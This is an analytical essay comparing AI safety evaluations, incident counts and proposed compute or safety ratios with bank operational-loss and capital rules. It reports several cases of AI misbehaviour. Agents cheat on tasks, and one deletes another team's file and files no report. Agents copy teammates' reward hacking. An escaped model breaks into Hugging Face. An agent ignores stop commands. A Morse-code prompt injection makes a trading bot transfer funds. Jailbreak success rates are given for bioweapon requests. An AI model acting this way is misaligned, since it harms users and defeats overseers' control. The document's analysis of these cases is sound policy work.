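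Safety scores also depend on the test setup. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, lists how often an attempt to get help with biological weapons defeats a model's safeguards. The rate per attempt is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so OpenAI's model is about twice as safe on that measure. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 96% chance against the second. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a regulator would have to state the number of attempts allowed along with the score.

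### Gray Swan's cheating test

The same tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, comes closest to a common third-party measure of how AI agents behave. One company runs the same test on 20 models from different developers and publishes the results. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

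| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom models is far too large for chance to explain, but the order near the top is much less certain. The 25 scenarios come from 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The low end is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, which is also uncertain. A buyer could sensibly use the results to avoid the models at the bottom, but not to choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models.

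Different kinds of behaviour can produce the same average score. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model's cheating might be easy to fix or avoid, while the second's is a small risk in every task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can partly tell the two apart.

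The term "cheating rate" also has no common definition yet. UK AISI's 14.1% for GPT-5.4 covers attempts to break the rules of hacking tests, while Gray Swan's 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 covers cheating on ordinary tasks, so the matching rates don't show that the two models are equally honest. Other safety tests in the same tracker rank models differently. Google's newest models were among the strongest against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

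Gray Swan also tests agents whose behaviour may change when they work with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A low score for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave in a team.

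Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders can't rerun the test. They have to trust the company, much as investors trust a bank's auditor. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. None of this shows that the results are biased. A regulator who wanted to base penalties on them would still need a way to check them. The regulator would also need a rule setting the consequences of a given rate, which the tracker does not contain.

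### What a regulator would have to fix

To make scores comparable across developers, a regulator would have to settle at least five things, each at some cost.

| What to fix | What can happen otherwise | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A developer picks the set on which its model looks best | Public tasks invite training to the test, and outsiders can't recompute scores on private ones |
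| Setup and reasoning setting | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% or 100% | One setup may understate what some models can do, and it dates quickly |
| Number of tasks, runs and attempts | The same model scores 50% or 97% | More computing and more tasks to write |
| Grading, including cheated passes | An average of 26.1% looks like 41.5% | Experts have to read a large number of runs |
| Who runs the test | A developer reports its best result or tests half-heartedly | The tester needs staff and early access to models |

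Computing costs alone can be large. ARC Prize's twelve results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000 at list prices, and each run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's general policy. Five runs of each, to measure the effect of chance, would cost about $1.8m for one model on one benchmark. A large developer could afford that, but a small public institute that has to test dozens of models a year would need to be selective.

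More funding can't resolve the conflict between publishing the test tasks and keeping them secret. If the regulator publishes them, anyone can recompute a score, but developers can train on the answers, which will make the score a worse measure of the ability it is meant to test (Goodhart's law). If the regulator keeps them secret, a developer that fails can't check whether the test was fair.

As a workable compromise, the regulator could keep the current tasks secret, let a few independent laboratories rerun the tests, and publish each set of tasks after retiring it. Bank supervisors similarly read loan files that the public never sees. But scores on a new set can't be compared directly with earlier scores. If last year's model scored 80% on the old set and this year's scores 75% on the new one, the newer model may be weaker or the new tasks may be harder. To find out, the regulator would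 have to run some models on both sets each time the tasks changed, before developers withdrew the older models.

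## AI incident counts compared with banks' operational loss data

Incident counts appeal to regulators because they record real harm from AI systems in use, which evaluations are meant to predict from a model's behavior in tests. Banks already record their operational losses in a common format, and in some countries a history of high losses raises the capital they must hold.

### What a bank records

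An operational loss is a bank's loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* includes fines and legal settlements but excludes losses from bad strategy or a damaged reputation. It has seven types of loss event:

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee hides a trade |
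| External fraud | A hacker steals money |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An injured worker claims compensation |
| Clients, products and business practices | Staff mislead customers about a product |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood destroys a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops payments |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount |

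A bank counts an event if it cost at least €20,000 over the past ten years, after subtracting any money recovered. If a hacker steals €5m and the insurer owes €3m of it, the net loss falls to €2m only once the insurer has paid. Costs from different years are added together, so an event that cost €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next counts, with a total of €23,000.

The bank records when an event happened, when it discovered the event and when it entered the loss in its accounts. It uses the last of these dates to assign the loss to a year. It also groups losses with the same root cause, so a data breach that leads to fraud against 5,000 customers counts as one event.

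Auditors must regularly review how the bank collects its loss records, and supervisors should check their quality from time to time. The accounts also make a loss harder to overlook, because someone has to explain where the money went.

### How losses raise a bank's capital requirement

The calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based mainly on its interest, fee and trading income over three years. The base charge is 12% of the first €1bn, 15% of the next €29bn and 18% of anything above that. If the hypothetical bank with €100bn of assets has a business indicator of €2bn, its base charge is €120m plus €150m, or €270m.

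The bank then multiplies its average yearly losses over the past ten years by 15 to get its loss component. With average losses of €36m, the loss component is €540m. A multiplier compares this with the base charge:

$$\text{Multiplier} = \ln\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{\text{loss component}}{\text{base charge}}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

Here *e* is about 2.718, so the multiplier is exactly 1 when the two amounts are equal. For this bank the multiplier is ln(1.718 + 2^0.8), or 1.24, so the capital requirement is about €335m. This requirement adds €4.2bn to the bank's RWA and lowers its CET1 ratio under the standard weights from 10% to 9.1%.

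| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €146m |
| €18m | €270m | 1.00 | €270m |
| €36m | €540m | 1.24 | €335m |
| €72m | €1,080m | 1.56 | €421m |
| €360m | €5,400m | 2.54 | €686m |

Because of the logarithm, required capital rises more slowly than losses. A bank with ten times this bank's losses would need only about twice as much capital. But recording losses honestly still increases the capital a bank must hold. One extra loss of €10m adds €1m to the yearly average and about €3m to the requirement for ten years. If the bank recorded only half of its losses, it would need €65m less capital.

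A bank whose loss records are too poor to use must hold at least the base charge. Under that rule alone, this bank could keep bad records and hold €270m instead of €335m. Supervisors may therefore set a multiplier above 1, and the bank must disclose that it has left out its loss data.

### Why several countries ignore the loss record

The Basel Committee lets national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes past losses from the calculation. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and India use loss history, while Australia, the EU and the UK do not. In September 2024, American regulators proposed to leave it out. The hypothetical bank would need €335m of capital in Switzerland and €270m in the EU, a difference of nearly 0.2 percentage points in its CET1 ratio.

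ORX reports that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave three reasons for its choice. First, the formula responds too weakly to very large losses. Second, such losses are rare and unlike one another, so one does little to predict the next. Third, old losses lose relevance as a bank's business changes, but the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year.

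Suppose the hypothetical bank lost €360m in a single scandal and nothing else in ten years. Its average annual loss is €36m, so it needs €335m of capital, the same as a bank that loses €36m every year. Once the scandal falls outside the ten-year window, the requirement drops to €146m, although the bank is no safer.

The British regulator objects that past losses predict future ones poorly, but it does not accuse banks of hiding them. Setting the multiplier to 1 still removes one reason to hide losses. Banks with a business indicator above €1bn must publish ten years of losses, even in countries that don't trust the loss record as a basis for a minimum capital requirement.

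Even the published totals are not fully comparable, because supervisors may raise the recording threshold to €100,000 for these larger banks. If the hypothetical bank has 1,000 losses of €50,000 every year, it reports €50m under the lower threshold and nothing under the higher one.

### Pooled records and press reports

One bank rarely has enough large losses to learn much from, so banks also pool their loss data anonymously through an association called ORX. This shows each bank more of what can go wrong, but a €100m loss at a global bank may be a poor guide to what the same failure would cost a small one. Banks that volunteer their data may also keep better records than others.

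Other databases collect losses from press reports, which cover large losses more often than small ones. Suppose banks suffer 2,000 small losses and 20 huge ones, and journalists report 1% of the small losses and 90% of the huge ones. The database will contain 20 small losses and 18 huge ones. Huge losses will look almost as common as small ones, though they make up only about 1% of the number of losses. The main public counts of AI incidents also come from press reports and have the same problem.

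### Two public counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world. People submit news reports, and editors group them into numbered incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. Atherton had counted 108 between November 2025 and January 2026.

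That is an increase of 37%, but it does not show that harm rose by 37%. After noticing fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without them, the increase would be 23%. Some other new entries describe events from as far back as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

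The reported total for a given year also varies by source and date. Globaia, a website that tracks AI failures, gives the database's 2025 figure as 362, which it credits to Stanford's AI Index. TechRound gives 346. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the editors keep adding incidents to past years. This year's count is therefore less complete than last year's when the two are compared.

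The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, some 12 times the highest number in Atherton's roundup. Software finds the entries in news coverage and writes the reasons for classifying each one. Entries are either incidents, which involve actual harm, or hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Warnings count as hazards, so the monitor added an entry when Elon Musk told interviewers that AI could wipe out humanity. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December were hazards.

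The dates can also be misleading. Another entry for 2 December concerns Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement over pirated books, reached the year before. A bank that dated its losses by news stories instead of by its accounts could record the same loss in several different years.

The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework, a standard set of fields for describing an incident. The EU wants its own reporting rules to fit both the framework and the monitor, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Shared fields would make it easier to merge records from different countries but would not make those records complete.

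### What developers must report to governments

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

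- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

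A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same four categories. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

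One of the EU's two sets of incident-reporting duties covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises a serious incident as one in which such a system kills someone or badly harms their health, irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, violates fundamental rights, or seriously damages property or the environment. An event that may lead to such harm also counts. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

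A later law postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before lawmakers adopted that law, lists incident reporting among the duties that would move to late 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. The article on incident reporting is in a different chapter, so its date is less clear. In practice, there may be little to report until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

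The other set covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has published a separate template for these, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include the cause, the harm and the model's role, which is more than a bank has to publish about a single loss.

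No regulator appears to have published a total from these duties yet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to California's reporting portal, explains what to file but gives no figures. SB 53 requires annual reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's begin a year later. Both states' reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they will show roughly how many incidents the state reviewed but not which developers had them. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions the state shares with lawmakers and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

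### One stabbing under six definitions

In May 2025, an attacker stabbed three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after reportedly using ChatGPT to plan the attack. None of the legal duties applied at the time, so the table shows how each definition would have treated the attack.

| Record or rule | Would the attack count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as Incident 1489 | The press linked an AI system to real harm |
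| OECD monitor | Probably, as an incident | Same reason |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | It fits none of the four categories |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | Probably not | A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | It depends on whether the model's help led to the injuries |
| Basel definition, applied to OpenAI | Only if OpenAI paid out at least €20,000 | It measures the firm's own costs |

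The American laws would not cover the attack even if 60 pupils had been hurt, because a person carried it out with a knife. Lawmakers wrote these laws for catastrophes and reasonably left ordinary crime to other laws. A developer could therefore truthfully report zero critical safety incidents in a year when the AI Incident Database linked its chatbot to several violent attacks.

The laws could also fail to cover an event much closer to their purpose, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI model. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1bn, the break-in would count only under the fourth category, which requires the model to have deceived OpenAI.

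### Severity, usage and blame

Banks measure every loss in money, so they can add the loss from a clerical error to the loss from a fraud. The AI Incident Database gives each incident one number, however serious the incident is, so a count treats them all equally. One of the 148 incidents concerns a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. A third concerns chatbots that misidentified a photograph of the graves.

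Money would be an imperfect unit for measuring harm from AI. A bank's record covers only what the bank pays, and much of the harm from AI falls on people the developer never compensates. If Anthropic kept a record under the Basel rules, the $1.5bn settlement over pirated books would probably dominate it. The rules average losses over ten years and multiply the result by 15, so the settlement would add $2.25bn to the company's loss component, though it is unrelated to whether the company's models could help someone build a weapon. A severity scale for AI would need separate measures for deaths, injuries, financial damage and perhaps loss of control, and regulators would have to agree on how to weight them before combining them into a single number.

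A count also needs a denominator. The Basel formula divides losses by a charge that depends on the bank's income. Suppose one AI developer has 40 incidents and 800 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 50 million users. The second has fewer incidents but four times as many per user. The per-user comparison may still be unfair if the first developer's users mostly ask for recipes and the second's let AI agents run their servers. Hours of agent activity might be a better denominator for some risks, but developers would have to publish them under a common definition.

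The OECD monitor's only denominator is the amount of news about AI. It reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could happen because AI became safer or because journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as share prices. Raw counts are also hard to interpret because they don't account for how many people use AI. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, which means they more than doubled in two years. If the number of AI users quadrupled over the same period, incidents per user would have fallen by over 40%.

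Losses are easier to assign in banking than AI incidents are, because the bank that pays for a loss records it. If a contractor makes a mistake and covers the cost itself, the bank records no loss. In May 2026, an X user reportedly hid instructions in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. The incident could count against xAI, the bot's operator or, if the user is to blame, neither. The RAISE Act expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Developers should be able to argue this, but a regulator comparing them needs one rule for assigning each incident, and the current laws don't contain one.

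### Why a high count may mean honest reporting

Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely, finds 60 and reports them all. The other finds 10 and reports those. A reader who ranks them by reported incidents will prefer the second developer, even though it missed 90 incidents.

The second developer may not have broken the law. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor for incidents has little to report. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. New York's reporting period can begin a little earlier, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but the developer must still have collected the facts to support that belief.

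Developers that do find an incident may not report it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1m for a first failure to report and $3m for later ones, but only if someone notices the failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of California's law supports its point, since it contains nothing like the regular audits of a bank's loss data.

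A regulator could at least estimate how complete a developer's reporting is. Suppose journalists and researchers uncover 20 incidents that the developer had a duty to report, and the regulator's files already contain 15 of them. The developer has probably reported about three quarters of its incidents. This estimate works only if outsiders find incidents independently of the reports. If a developer reports mainly the incidents it expects to become public anyway, its reporting will look more complete than it is. Still, the share of incidents reported would be a fairer basis for judging developers than the number of reports.

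### Disasters too rare to count

Incident counts are least useful for the risks that frontier safety frameworks cover. A developer whose practices carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year would have a 35% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% for a developer whose annual risk was 0.1%. If neither had a catastrophe in that time, both would have an incident count of zero.

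Pooling incident data across AI developers helps less than pooling loss data across banks. If ten similar developers went ten years without a catastrophe, those 100 developer-years would still be compatible with an annual risk of about 3% for each developer, which no society would accept from a nuclear plant. AI developers also replace their models several times a year, so a ten-year record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more. The British regulator's doubts about old bank losses therefore apply even more strongly to AI incident data.

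The number of small AI incidents can't simply be used to estimate the risk of large ones. A developer might halve the number of fabricated legal quotations its model produces without changing the chance that the model helps someone make a pathogen. The two failures have different causes, and a combined total would mostly reflect fabricated quotations because they are more common.

### What near misses are good for

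Supporters of incident reporting can accept all these objections, because ranking developers is not its only purpose. The AI Incident Database compares itself to databases in aviation, where investigators study close calls to prevent crashes. In February 2026 an AI agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, despite commands to stop. A bank would record nothing if no money was lost. But an engineer can learn from this case that a stop command may fail, and can test for the same fault in a system where the consequences would be worse. The engineer doesn't need to know how often such failures happen to do this.

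Learning from incidents requires candid, detailed reports, but ranking developers by incident count gives them a reason to file fewer. In the United States, pilots can report close calls confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The European Commission similarly says that reporting a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

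California's law protects candour by keeping reports confidential, but it captures few near misses because three of its four categories require actual harm. Confidentiality also limits what other developers can learn, since an aggregated count such as "two losses of control" would not show their engineers which safeguard failed. To help engineers, the state would have to publish anonymised accounts of how each incident happened. There are so few frontier developers that readers might often guess which one was involved.

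## Proposals for capital-style ratios in AI

Training compute, evaluation scores and incident counts each leave out something a regulator needs to know. Several researchers have therefore proposed adjusting or combining such figures, much as bank regulators multiply loans by risk weights. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) contains an early, one-sentence version, which suggests that regulators could require frontier developers to make "proportional investments in safety research", just as large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. The paper does not say what the investments should be proportional to.

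Later proposals are more specific. They differ in how much they leave to judgement:

| Proposal | What someone can count | What someone has to judge | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted compute and testing | Training compute, hours of testing | How autonomous a model is, how far its actions reach, how independent its testers are | The developer and outside evaluators, using standard tables |
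| Tradable compute permits | Training compute | How much a developer's safeguards reduce risk | Independent evaluators, whose findings inform the regulator |
| A minimum share for safety research | Computing time | Which work is safety research | The developer, with auditors checking |
| A limit on the probability of disaster | Very little | The probability | Outside assessors |

Nobody appears to have piloted any of them yet.

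### Mehta's three measures

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the fullest scheme, which covers models that developers run inside their own companies. These are often the most capable versions, and most legal duties begin only when a model goes on the market.

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

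*C* is training compute in FLOP. *A* is autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is reach, the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \times \iota_i \times \alpha_i$$

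For each group of testers, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is a weight of up to 1 for independence from the developer, and *α* is a weight for access. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it, 0.4 for use through an interface with raised limits, and 0.2 for black-box testing, where testers see only the model's answers. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but they have a large effect. If the testers are fully independent, 1,000 hours of black-box testing count as 200, while 300 hours with full access count as 300.

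The alignment robustness score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. Mehta describes what should go into it but gives no formula, so two testers could calculate different scores from the same results.

Mehta's scheme draws on Basel but contains no ratio. It compares each measure with its own threshold and uses the results to decide which restrictions apply. These restrictions, which Mehta calls buffers, include tighter network isolation and compulsory audits. They limit what a model can do but do not provide money to pay for damage.

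### Model X

Mehta's worked example is Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a developer's own researchers use. Its reach extends beyond those users because it can write code into a pipeline that feeds other systems. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR, best estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Top tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
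| ECAR, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted red-team hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | Results of a standing set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so its autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. The scheme uses the upper end of each range, which puts Model X in the top tier, while the best estimate would have put it in a lower one. This gives developers a reason to disclose more, which the voluntary frameworks mostly do not.

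The testers worked 1,680 hours in total, which count as 588 after weighting. The developer's own team put in 1,200 hours with full access, but its independence weight of 0.3 reduces them to 360. Outside contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32. Model X fails all three measures, so the developer has to suspend the agent's access to the code pipeline, restrict its network connections, stop adding users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

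Halving the estimate of reach halves the ECAR. If an evaluator put the top of the range for reach at 0.125 instead of 0.25, the cautious estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and Model X would leave the top tier. The requirements of 1,000 hours and 0.75 apply to the top tier, and the example gives none for lower tiers, so a single change of judgement could relax everything at once. Mehta is right that a developer can't escape the restrictions by testing less, since low hours and a low robustness score each tighten them, but an optimistic estimate of reach could still loosen them.

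Reach can also fall even if the model doesn't change. If a rival released a model with twice the reach of the previous leader, Model X's 0.15 would become 0.075. Scores for the surcharge on global systemically important banks shift in the same way. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage because the standard keeps up with the industry.

But the moving scale weakens another part of the scheme. Mehta wants restrictions to tighten across the industry when capabilities surge, much as the countercyclical buffer tightens requirements for banks. The proposed signal is based partly on growth in the leading developers' combined ECAR. If every frontier model became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and so would that total. The signal also uses dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, which should detect such a jump, but then those measures,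 rather than ECAR growth, would trigger the tightening.

A developer could improve all three measures without making anyone safer. Distillation would lower the compute figure. The 8-billion-parameter student from the section on training compute took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even with the maximum autonomy and reach it would have about a twentieth of Model X's best-estimate ECAR. Mehta does not say whether "effective" compute would include the compute used for the larger model that taught it. To make up Model X's shortfall of 412 weighted hours, the developer could have its own staff spend about 1,370 more hours repeating earlier work. Mehta would discount repeated work, but someone would have to decide what counts as repetition. The developer could improve the third measure by training the model on the kinds of task in a standing test suite.

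Mehta expects gaming and proposes remedies borrowed from Basel. Evaluators would use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, developers would publish their own ECAR next to the standard one, and outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for misreporting. Banks already publish modelled and standardised figures side by side, and the comparison is useful because the standard weights depend on facts such as the size of a loan relative to the value of a house. A table for reach would need similar facts, such as how many systems accept a model's code without human review. Mehta leaves the tables to a future pilot.

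### Permits to train

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a market in training compute. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. (*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes tradable allowances, but to encourage efficiency and sustainability.)

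Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it were 0.5 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require permits for 5 × 10²⁵ or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively. Unlike a plain compute threshold, the multiplier would reduce the permits required of developers with better safeguards.

The multiplier then determines how much training the cap allows. Under a cap of 10²⁷ weighted FLOP, developers with an average multiplier of 1 can use 10²⁷ FLOP. If evaluators lower the average to 0.5, developers can use twice as much. That may be fine if the safeguards halve the risk. If evaluators have overrated the safeguards, the cap allows more risk than before, just as low risk weights let banks lend more on the same capital. Developers would have a strong incentive to prepare for the evaluations that set the multiplier. They could also split a large run into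 pieces too small to need permits, as Christoph acknowledges.

Trading permits raises a further difficulty, because a dangerous training run is still dangerous after the developer has paid for it. With carbon dioxide, it does not matter which factory buys the permit, since a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine when a risky activity may go ahead. A permit system would use compute for nearly that purpose, although the multiplier makes the measure less crude.

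Christoph answers that imperfect pricing is better than none. The EU's carbon market began in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. But those regulators could measure emissions and see that the first cap was too loose. A regulator of compute permits could measure compute just as well, but would have no comparable measurement to show that a multiplier of 0.5 should have been 0.8.

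### A fixed share for safety research

Requiring developers to devote a set share of their resources to safety looks simpler, because it needs no risk score. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that companies devote about 5% of their compute to safety research at first and eventually at least 25%. It would also reserve 70% for outside customers. That would eventually leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so the plan would slow development as well as support safety research.

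The published shares are hard to compare because they have different denominators. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two of the shares in the table, one pledged by OpenAI and one called for by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers.

| Source | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | The compute it had secured by then, over four years |
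| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets, with ethical use included |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | About 6% | Research and development compute in one week |

Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of the metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because this 6% is a share of research compute, it is not directly comparable with the 25%. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research and development took the other 73%, safety work used about 4.4% of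 the total.

The numerator is even less certain. Gan notes that the 6% is based on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic plans its computing as one pool instead of tracking it by workload. Published accounts don't help much. Epoch AI divides spending at three AI companies into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, but does not list safety separately.

A company could raise its share of safety compute by relabelling capability research as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. It therefore proposes that auditors enforce publication instead of policing the distinction. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they did with the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used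 this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. The group acknowledges that companies may keep their newest methods out of work they must publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that need it most.

Auditors would also have to confirm how much compute each project used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload in a database that feeds public disclosures. They judge the basic version too weak to stop companies that want to cheat, and suggest further measures to limit the error.

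Even an accurately reported safety share measures effort, which can be only loosely related to risk, as Gan's economic model shows. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when 5% of compute goes to safety. A constant safety share of about 15% lowers the chance to 58%. Spending about 26% early on and 5% later lowers it to 52% at the same cost to customers, so a rule based only on a constant percentage misses the value of acting early. If the danger continues after the period in the model, a comparable fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

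The comparison with bank capital is also weaker than Vipra and Korinek imply. Capital is available to cover unexpected losses, whereas money spent on research last year cannot cover any losses when a model fails.

The think tank IFP prefers a conditional duty. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, developers would have incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid a constant minimum, but regulators would need a way to tell when the risk had passed the threshold. Governments have not yet required developers to devote a set share of resources to safety. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised monitoring and independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety.

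### A limit on the probability itself

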